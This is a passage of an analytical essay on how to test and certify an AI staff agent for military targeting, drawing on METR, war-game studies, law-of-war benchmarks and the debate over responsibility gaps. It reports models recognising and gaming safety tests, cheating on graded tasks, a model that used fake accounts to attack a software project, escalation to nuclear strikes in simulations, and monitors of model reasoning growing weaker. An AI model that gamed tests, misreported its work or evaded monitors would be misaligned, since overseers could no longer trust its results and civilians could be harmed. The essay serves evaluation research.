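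### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Language models, unlike munitions, keep becoming too capable for the tests used to measure them. When a model passes nearly every task in a set, testers learn only that its ability is somewhere above the hardest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that when METR used its tasks to test Anthropic's Opus 4.6 early that year, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

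In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues used much longer tasks and some that require judgment. This raised the limit of what they could measure but made the measurements less certain in other ways. The human completion times are mostly estimates, and there are few judgment tasks, so METR can't easily predict how fast models will improve at them, according to Faisal. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

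Measuring people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of writing the tasks. A military that wanted to compare the agent with officers on week-long planning problems would face similar costs and would have to take the officers away from their jobs.

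Without good human times, the scale becomes uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in those times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend's doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

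METR's work is therefore good evidence that agents are improving quickly, but a commander can't use it to find the precise limit of what a particular agent can do. It is even less useful for judging high reliability. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because measuring them would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Scores on tidy tasks can also be too high. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that extrapolations from METR's tests give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's workplace data imply, and 41 times longer than Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and the workplace tasks differ from METR's in many ways.

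Testers may have less time for all this. Some outside evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a munition, a language model can produce reasoning that identifies a situation as a test, and it may then act differently than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators call this test awareness or evaluation awareness. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests and may adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

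Test awareness occurs in models from more than one company and country. In Chinese models, it rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In one test, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a note that the scenario was probably fictional.

A better score is hard to interpret if the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose one version of the staff agent opened files it had no permission to use in 30% of test scenarios, and its replacement does so in only 3%, but the replacement's reasoning also mentions a possible test much more often. Some or all of the drop could then be due to the replacement suspecting a test.

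An agent's low rate of bad behaviour in tests could come from better training, or from the agent recognising that it is being tested, in which case the rate could be higher in use. No one can tell which from the score alone, and even experts with full access to the results may not be able to. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of training or because of test awareness.

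Suppose the staff agent gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, but its reasoning mentions a possible test in 90% of them. Only 300 trials show how it behaves when it gives no sign of suspecting a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions is 1% instead of 0.1%. Setting aside the other 2,700 trials is cautious, because a model can mention a test and still act as it otherwise would. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so even the 300 trials may be biased. Running 30,000 trials would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

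Test awareness can also cause mistakes when the situation is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

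An agent in a headquarters might mistake a real operation for an exercise, because military exercises imitate operations closely, often with the same staff, software and forms. It might then propose a strike that it would otherwise have rejected. Testers could check for this by giving the agent the same case with different evidence about whether the operation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning described the situation as simulated. A pass is less informative if the model suspected that it was being tested.

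Testers can reduce the problem by making their scenarios more realistic, and can sometimes check whether a model is deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how a review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing so. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model, and a military would depend on its vendor in the same way.

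### Models that cheat

The METR review also found many cases in which GPT-5 cheated, meaning that it got credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Suppose every strike order must state that the agent has checked the list of protected sites, and an automatic grader looks for that statement. An agent that writes the statement without checking the list will pass.

Undetected cheating adds false successes to the score. If an agent passes 90 of 100 trials but cheated in 8 of those passes, it really passed only 82. Undetected cheating also undermines the failure-rate formula, which assumes that a trial without a recorded failure was a success. Even one such run in 100 would be ten times the failure rate that 3,000 clean trials are supposed to rule out. Cheating can also spread among agents that work together, so testing each agent alone may underestimate how often they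 cheat.

Testers have to check how the agent got its answer as well as the answer itself. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and then has several people review them. For the staff agent, a grader could compare the order with the log of tool calls to confirm that the agent ran the search of protected sites. This makes each trial slower, but the log is stronger evidence of the search than a sentence in the order.

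### What weapon-style testing does well

Even with these problems, testers can learn things about an agent that no examiner could learn about a captain. They can give it 3,000 different cases in a week, while a captain would need years to work through that many and would learn from the early ones. They can also test several hundred examples of a rare situation, such as a bridge with a clinic nearby, instead of waiting for one to come up.

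If the software saves everything the model received, testers can rerun a case with exactly the same input. If the reports mention a market, for example, testers can then remove it and see whether the agent's proposal changes. If the agent proposes the same strike with the same reasoning either way, it probably gave the market no weight. This test would be less reliable with a human captain, who would remember the earlier version and guess what the examiner wanted. Because a model's output can vary between identical runs, testers should repeat both versions several times.

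A military can also limit the agent to an operating envelope that testers have covered well. It might allow the agent to find reports about a bridge, check coordinates and list nearby protected sites, but not to recommend a strike. Someone can check the answers to the permitted tasks, so the failure-rate formula works much better for them. The envelope excludes the use of judgment that made the agent attractive, but many hours of staff work don't require judgment. Administrators can enforce much of the envelope by removing tools and permissions, which is more dependable than instructing the agent to stay within it.

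Automation makes frequent retesting practical. Each time someone edits the instructions, software could run several thousand cases with checkable answers overnight and block the new version if it fails. Testers would need to keep adding cases that the vendor hasn't seen. Graders would still have to read a sample of the proposals that involve judgment.

Monitoring in service avoids some of the problems of artificial tests, because the work is real. Suppose experienced officers thoroughly check a random 3% of the agent's 1,000 daily proposals. After 100 days they've checked 3,000. If they find no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, and it applies to the conditions the headquarters met. If the vendor replaces the model after 30 days, the officers have checked only 900 proposals and the bound is 0.33%. Frequent updates therefore weaken the evidence from service as well as from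 tests.

Checking every action as it happens is harder. Developers often use one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning, and can block an action before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening in new models, some faster than they expected. A military could still use such monitors, but would be unwise to approve an agent on the assumption that they'll catch its mistakes.

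### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that rigorous certification protects people better than a human in control at the moment of attack. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls for "meaningful human certification" in place of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners against autonomous weapons demand. She considers control ill-defined, because it could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away or watching it until impact with a few seconds to call it off. In either case, the person may lack time and information.

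Her evidence comes from two disasters. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar aircraft had let the helicopters into the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft didn't know. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

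In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The weapon worked, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process didn't catch the mistake.

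The F-15 pilots faced a moving, uncertain target under time pressure. People make many mistakes in those conditions, but Cummings thought machines would do worse, because the image-recognition systems of 2019 could fail to recognise a bus lying on its side. But she points out that a Tomahawk missile is already more accurate than a pilot against fixed, well-mapped targets. The most useful human decision comes earlier, when planners choose the target and decide under what conditions an attack is legitimate.

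She therefore proposes certification at two levels. People certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Separately, the manufacturer and the military prove through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances, with safeguards against hacking. If a weapon proved significantly better, she thinks the military would be obliged to use it.

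This is a strong argument against treating a human signature as a safeguard in itself. It also gives testers a useful benchmark, since a commander choosing between an agent and a tired officer needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes. But two disasters don't show how often people make such mistakes, because they leave out the missions that went well. Cummings also acknowledges that engineers don't yet know how to predict the errors of systems that learn from data.

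Her two levels suit the munition better than the staff agent. The agent works at the first level, helping to choose the targets that people are supposed to certify. The embassy bombing began with a mistake at that level, in a mission that required no split-second decision. An agent might have prevented it by comparing the coordinates with other sources, or repeated it by trusting the same faulty map. A commander could catch such an error only by checking the target against information that didn't come from the agent.

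To apply her "better than human" standard to the agent, a military would first have to measure how often its targeting officers make serious mistakes. If they make one in every 1,000 proposals, the agent would need to complete about 3,000 independent trials without one to show that it does better. The officers would need a similar test, and the graders shouldn't know whether a person or the agent wrote each proposal. The graders would also have to agree on which proposals were mistakes.

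## What happens if an agent is examined as a person?

No military requires a captain to complete 3,000 trials. A joint terminal attack controller can qualify after 12 successful controls, though 12 successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Commanders accept such a small sample because they already know a lot about the candidate. A military could examine the staff agent in the same way, with a written paper, an oral board and a few observed missions, but it would be relying on a small sample without most of that background knowledge.

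### Why short examinations work for people

An invented example shows how much that knowledge contributes. Suppose past trainees show that 90% of those who finish the schooling mishandle one control in 50, and the other 10% mishandle three in ten. A weak trainee has a 1.4% chance of getting through 12 controls without a mistake, and a good one has a 78% chance. Among those who pass, about one in 500 is weak, and the average failure rate is close to 2%, not 22%. Twelve controls are enough because the examiner only has to distinguish between two kinds of trainee that instructors have seen many times.

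Nobody has comparable records for a new agent. It might mishandle one case in 50, or it might handle all 12 sampled cases perfectly and then fail whenever a report uses an unfamiliar map grid, a kind of failure that examiners know is rare in people.

Examinations of people also leave out many abilities because every candidate already has them. A captain who has spent the morning in the headquarters will probably notice if the northern sector has gone quiet. If a database link has failed, an agent's input may not show that reports are missing.

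Current models have a good deal of common sense, and their answers usually take account of everyday facts, such as that schools are empty at night. But they often lack the combinations of abilities that people tend to have. An officer who plans a complicated strike well can almost certainly count the aircraft in it. METR found that models can be far better at programming than at judgment. An examiner who sees the agent do something difficult therefore can't assume that it will manage easier things.

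An officer's examination is also more informative because officers fear the consequences of their decisions. A captain doesn't want to kill children, face a court martial or lose the respect of the staff, and will still feel that way under pressure from a general. None of this restrains the agent. Developers can train a model to give cautious answers, but examiners would have to test whether it stays cautious under pressure from a deadline or a forceful commander.

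Finally, the military can learn about a captain's past from school reports, former commanders and a security investigation. An agent is formed mostly at the company that trains it, and the military may see little of the record. The agent's training data may even have included the examination. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' military decisions, uses cases from real wars and excludes any that a model seemed to have memorised. The full check for memorisation requires a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could run it only on models that anyone can download.

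### What a driving test leaves out

Engineers had the same argument about self-driving cars. Philip Koopman, a specialist in their safety, thinks a road test is helpful but nowhere near enough. He argues on his blog that in good engineering, designers first make sure a system will do the right thing and then test it to confirm that their process worked, so a road test can't replace evidence about the process.

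A road test works for people because it assumes the driver is human. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that the examiner doesn't test how a candidate would handle a new situation or whether the candidate has common sense. Licensing authorities cover those qualities indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and an official's brief look at the person driving. This works because they have long experience with how people's abilities develop, and because insurance is mandatory. No test alone can establish that a self-driving car has mature judgment.

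Others still want a driving test for machines. Fortune (2024) reported Henry Liu's argument that such a test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, much as the human test does with incompetent drivers. Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Michigan, pairs a Driver Licensing Test with a separate Driving Intelligence Test that looks for safety-critical situations.

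Liu and Koopman disagree less than they seem to. A failed examination is strong evidence against any kind of candidate, but a pass is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. A board that sees the staff agent propose bombing a clinic has learned something useful in an afternoon, but if the agent makes no such proposal, the board still knows little about how it would act in cases the examination didn't cover.

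### Good marks, poor practice

Medicine offers better evidence on whether exam success carries over to practice, because models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues in Nature Medicine, reports a randomised experiment on whether such models help ordinary people. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

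The researchers then recruited 1,298 British adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups got help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person handled up to two cases, giving 600 responses per group.

Given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model did about as well at choosing a response and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

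Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. Users then didn't pick up many of the correct suggestions, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

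Bean and colleagues also checked whether an examination would have predicted these results. They gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. Simulated patients, played by another language model, weren't much better predictors. They got better results than the real participants, and the correlation between the two was weak. The Oxford Internet Institute drew a comparison with new medicines, which need clinical trials before the public can use them.

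Even experts may do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone again did best.

The models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. The participants were also acting out an illness, while planners would use the staff agent every day and learn how it behaves. The exact figures therefore don't carry over to a headquarters, but the same kinds of mistakes could easily occur there. A busy planner might leave the market out of a request, or skim past the one warning that mattered in a list of five. A board that hands the agent a complete case file tests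 the easier part of the job. It would learn more by examining the agent together with the planners who will use it.

### War games with language models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early experiments from 2024 in which researchers put language models through simulated crises. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the other, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Those models are obsolete, but newer ones are still sensitive to how a scenario is set up.

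In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran a longer game with three newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear power against the other two models and against a copy of itself, in 21 games overall. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

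Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. In two other games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In games against other models, it usually showed restraint and lost all four without a deadline, but won six of the eight with one. Under a deadline, its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. A board that tested GPT-5.2 only on cases without deadlines might have passed it as a cautious officer. Gemini made the same mistake in two games with deadlines, when it cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint in its reasoning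 just before GPT-5.2 launched the attack that defeated Gemini.

The design of the game explains some of this aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. Some scenarios also told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. Conceding had few of the benefits it has in a real crisis. Because deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and 21 games are too few to be sure of every pattern.

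Jensen and colleagues instead used many more questions and kept them short. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers looked at what each model tended to choose and how consistently.

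In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. A human board would normally hear only one of those five answers and base its conclusions on it.

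It's unclear how officers would compare, because an officer who hears the same question five times will remember the first answer. But instructors can at least assume that an officer's approach to nuclear crises is related to his or her approach to arms control, whereas models that behaved alike in one of these fields often differed in another.

How an examiner introduces the test can also affect the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average went down.

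The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the biggest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was added, the number of civilian victims had the biggest effect for 12. The change happened mainly because success and public support mattered less, and there was no clear sign that civilian victims mattered more overall. Few boards would use such a blunt sentence, and starting a war isn't the same as choosing a target. But a board that tells the agent what the board is looking for may see different priorities from those that later shape real strike orders.

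### Tests of the law of war

Some newer tests are closer to the staff agent's job. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) resembles the written part of a captain's examination, with 519 questions based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. It tested 21 models and found substantial differences in how well they followed the rules.

Following a rule on paper is easier than following it in a long and confusing operation. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also scored the models' actions by the civilian casualties they would be likely to cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the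 early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short examination would have missed the most harmful behaviour.

Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 cases from wars since 1945, with the names removed. Each case contained a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target next to a protected building. Experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying with the law 92% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did worst, at 31%. A captain who broke the law in 8% of such cases, as the best model did, would soon lose the authority to choose targets.

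The models that noticed more of the legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that some violations were oversights. An automatic search for protected sites might prevent these. Refusals were a poor guide to compliance. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused cases linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a case from the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar. An examiner could easily mistake such selective refusals for moral judgment.

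The grading has two weaknesses. The three models that did the grading were also among the nine candidates, which may have raised their scores. The checklists also give fixed answers to some questions that the law leaves open. For proportionality, the experts used past cases to decide how to compare military advantage with civilian harm. An answer that departs from their checklist could be a mistake or a view that another good lawyer would defend.

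Tests like these are good for finding faults. One simulated order to bomb a hospital proves that the agent can produce such an order, however artificial the scenario. They are also useful for comparing two models, or one model with and without a deadline, because researchers can keep everything else the same. But a commander can't use them to predict how often the agent will go wrong in a particular headquarters, because the researchers chose the cases and the available actions, and no planner was there to ask a bad question or catch a bad answer. For similar reasons, Chupilkin warns against treating the models' low willingness to start a war as evidence that they are safe for military use.

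### One pass, many copies

When a captain passes, the commander gains one qualified officer, while a headquarters that passes an agent can put a hundred copies to work the same afternoon. This is a large part of the agent's appeal, but it also makes an examiner's mistake more serious. If 5% of the candidates a board passes are unfit, a force with 100 newly qualified officers has about five unfit ones, and the other 95 can work around them. If the force instead runs 100 copies of one agent the board passed, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are unfit, and no staff can work around that many. The average number of unfit workers is the same in both cases.

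Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. If two officers each overlook one protected site in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook the same site about once in 100. A second copy of the agent may misread the same report in the same way, which would keep the rate close to one in ten. A model from another company would probably be a better check, but it may share some mistakes because companies train their models on much of the same text.

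Copies of an agent can also come to behave differently from one another. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken. One is that evidence stays current, which may not hold once an agent starts adding to its memory. Two copies that pass on the same day and then spend two months in different headquarters will have built up different notes. They will still share any flaws in the model, but they may both behave somewhat differently from the agent that the board examined.

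Experience changes people too, although nobody re-examines a captain every week. A captain usually changes gradually, in front of colleagues who can tell when something is wrong. A headquarters that adopted a new model every 30 days would go through about 18 models between JTAC evaluations.

An agent can change a great deal while keeping the same name. Li and colleagues took three small models and compressed them by storing each of their numbers with fewer bits. Compliance with the law of war fell sharply:

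| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

The models' tactical decisions also got worse, but by a smaller proportion. None of these models was fit for the job to begin with, and larger ones may decline less. Still, a military that examined the full version of a model and fielded a compressed one would be relying on a different system's exam results.

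### The FAA's rule against personification

Civil aviation faces a similar question, since software might one day do much of a copilot's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has decided not to treat such software as a crew member. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, includes the principle "Avoid Personification", under which the industry should treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human".

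The FAA's first reason is responsibility. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility moves from the pilot to the system's designer, who must specify which duties remain with people. Describing the software as a colleague obscures this division and suggests that the software could be responsible.

The other reason is that machines fail differently from people. Pilots need to know what their automation does in each mode and how it malfunctions. If they think of it as human, they may expect human mistakes or try to reason with it in an emergency. Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, who warned that pilots who think this way can misjudge a system when they operate or troubleshoot it. The FAA is strict about not treating AI as a person. Under its roadmap,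 an AI system may do an autopilot's work but can't be a copilot, and the document avoids even mentioning trust in AI.

Both reasons apply to the staff agent. A planner who thinks of it as a junior captain will watch for a junior captain's mistakes, such as a hesitant or badly organised briefing, and may miss a fluent order that cites a nonexistent report. The FAA's warning about reasoning with software needs some adjustment, because a planner can argue with a language model and often change its answer. This makes the problem worse, because a planner who talks the agent out of its objection to a strike beside the market changes the text of the order without reducing the risk to the market.

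The principle is good advice on how to think about an agent, but it offers no way to test one. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Every new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance again. For a learning system, engineers would have to assure the learning itself, and the FAA regards how to do that as a subject for research. The staff agent has features of both, because its model is fixed but its memory grows.

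The FAA says that its existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems. Engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement for the aircraft, and they can't do that with the thousands of numbers in a neural network. Aircraft engineers at least start with clear requirements, such as staying away from other aircraft, while the staff agent's designers have no such requirements to start from.

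### When there is no specification

The lack of a specification is a good reason to keep examinations despite their faults. A military that rejects them as imprecise will have no precise test of the agent's judgment to replace them. It will probably test what is easy to score, such as coordinates and formatting, and learn nothing about whether the agent's proposals are wise. Armed forces already use scenarios, oral questioning and supervised practice to assess people's judgment, and for work without a specification these methods provide the only evidence available.

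Examiners would have to adapt them, though. For questions without a correct answer, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options, changing which country is making the decision, and testing related fields separately. They also suggest checking whether a multiple-choice question leaves out an answer that the model would otherwise give. A board for the staff agent could do all of this. Based on Payne's results, it could also set the same case with and without a deadline, and based on Chupilkin's, with and without telling the agent what the case tests. Because Drinkall's models did worse late in a simulation, the board should also set some cases at the end of a long session.

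To grade the answers, the board could measure how often experienced officers agree with each other. If two officers choose the same target in 80% of cases, an agent that agrees with them 80% of the time is within the normal range, and one that agrees 50% of the time needs a closer look. Officers can share a blind spot, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. An agent with a normal agreement rate may also make a few proposals that no officer would have made, so graders should read the unusual ones individually.

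Oral questioning works less well on an agent than on a captain. Earlier research that Chupilkin cites found that a model's explanation can omit what affected its answer. Sound reasoning may also have little effect on what the agent does next. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, then escalated dramatically on the same turn. An examiner who had asked about those risks would have heard an excellent answer. The board would learn more by rerunning the case with one fact changed, as weapon testers can. The board can also challenge a correct answer to see whether the agent abandons it when a senior officer disagrees.

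Supervised practice is the most useful of the three methods. It uses the headquarters' own reports and the agent's actual configuration, and it includes the planners, whose role Bean and colleagues found so important. For several months, officers could write their own proposals before seeing the agent's, and a panel could then compare the two without knowing which was which. This would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The panel would also need simulated cases for situations too rare to arise in those months.

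## Who answers when a certified agent errs?

Suppose the staff agent does well in those months of supervised practice, and the headquarters certifies it. Later a commander signs one of its orders, and a missile hits the northern bridge on a market day, killing thirty civilians. One report had mentioned that the market had moved to a different day, but the agent drafted the order using the old one. If a captain had made that mistake, the military could question, retrain, dismiss or court-martial the captain, but it's much less clear what it should do about an agent.

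### What accountability does

Holding an officer to account deters carelessness, compensates victims, expresses blame, helps the force learn and removes people who aren't fit for the job. An officer's qualification is worth trusting partly because officers are subject to military discipline, so it matters which of these functions would still work for an agent.

Deterrence doesn't work on the agent. A threat in its instructions might change its output, but so might any other sentence, and no penalty would follow if the agent ignored it. Deterrence can still work on people such as the commander who signed off on its use, the official who certified it and the managers of the company that built it, provided someone could penalise them.

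Victims of an agent's error could mostly still be compensated, because officers rarely pay compensation themselves. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the US government paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. A state can pay for an agent's error in the same way. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, which would include signing an agent's order. But it owes compensation only if it broke the law, and an honest mistake often doesn't break the law. Crootof has proposed closing that gap with "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations even if nobody had committed a crime.

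Blame is harder to replace, because a court martial establishes in public that a killing was wrong and who did it. Deleting a model does neither, and a family in the market town would be right to doubt that it was justice. An inquiry could still publish the agent's logs, which may give the family a fuller account of what happened than a captain's memory would.

A military can learn more reliably from an agent's mistakes than from a person's. After an accident, the captain involved learns a lot, colleagues learn something, and people who arrive two years later may learn nothing. With an agent, engineers can add the market case to its tests and change the instructions of every copy the same day. But they would have to check that the change hadn't caused new mistakes, and if the fault was in the model, only the company could retrain it.

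In principle, a military can also remove an agent from duty. Removing one person from nuclear duty takes a formal procedure, while an administrator can switch off every copy of the agent in a minute. In practice, a headquarters may depend on the agent too heavily to switch it off. When the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude, it gave its organisations up to 180 days to remove it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

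A military could withdraw and correct an agent, but not punish it. Whether that's enough depends on whether a person can answer for the agent's errors.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be able to answer for the errors of a machine that learns in use. People normally hold an operator responsible for a machine because the operator can predict and control what it does, but a machine that learns in use may do things that neither its operator nor its maker could have predicted. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

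Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. In his example, an aircraft run by sophisticated AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they don't justify the attack. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. To deny enemies even this is to treat them like vermin.
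2. The programmers can't fairly answer if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it made choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence an autonomous machine's actions but don't determine them.
4. The machine can't, because answering for a crime means being open to punishment, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer.
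5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Like Crootof, Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers, who act independently but can't fairly answer for what they do.

He thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, so the problem seems not to apply to the staff agent. But he also described a fighter pilot whose software sorts radar contacts into friends and enemies and shows them as icons. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot can still answer for the attack. A commander who signs orders written by the agent is in much the same position.

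Most critics dispute the third step. Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, argues that people who deploy a weapon are morally responsible for the harm if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. In his view, designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share the responsibility. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer took that risk. But he denies that this reasoning applies to machines that really choose their own targets.

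In the staff agent's case, Miller's argument is more convincing. The commander didn't control which sentence the agent overlooked, but did control whether to use the agent near a market, how long to spend checking its order and whether to read the test results first. A military would want a commander to answer for those decisions.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) replies similarly to the second step, arguing that programmers can fairly be held responsible because they control when and how a machine learns and can predict its general behaviour. This argument is less convincing for language models. Anthropic, for example, didn't intend Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's software project during AISI's test.

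Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer, but propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A general who did so would presumably read the agent's test results carefully. Consent also makes it less unfair to blame the general for something nobody could foresee. But the promise means little if generals who make it are never penalized.

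### Shared responsibility and unpunished mistakes

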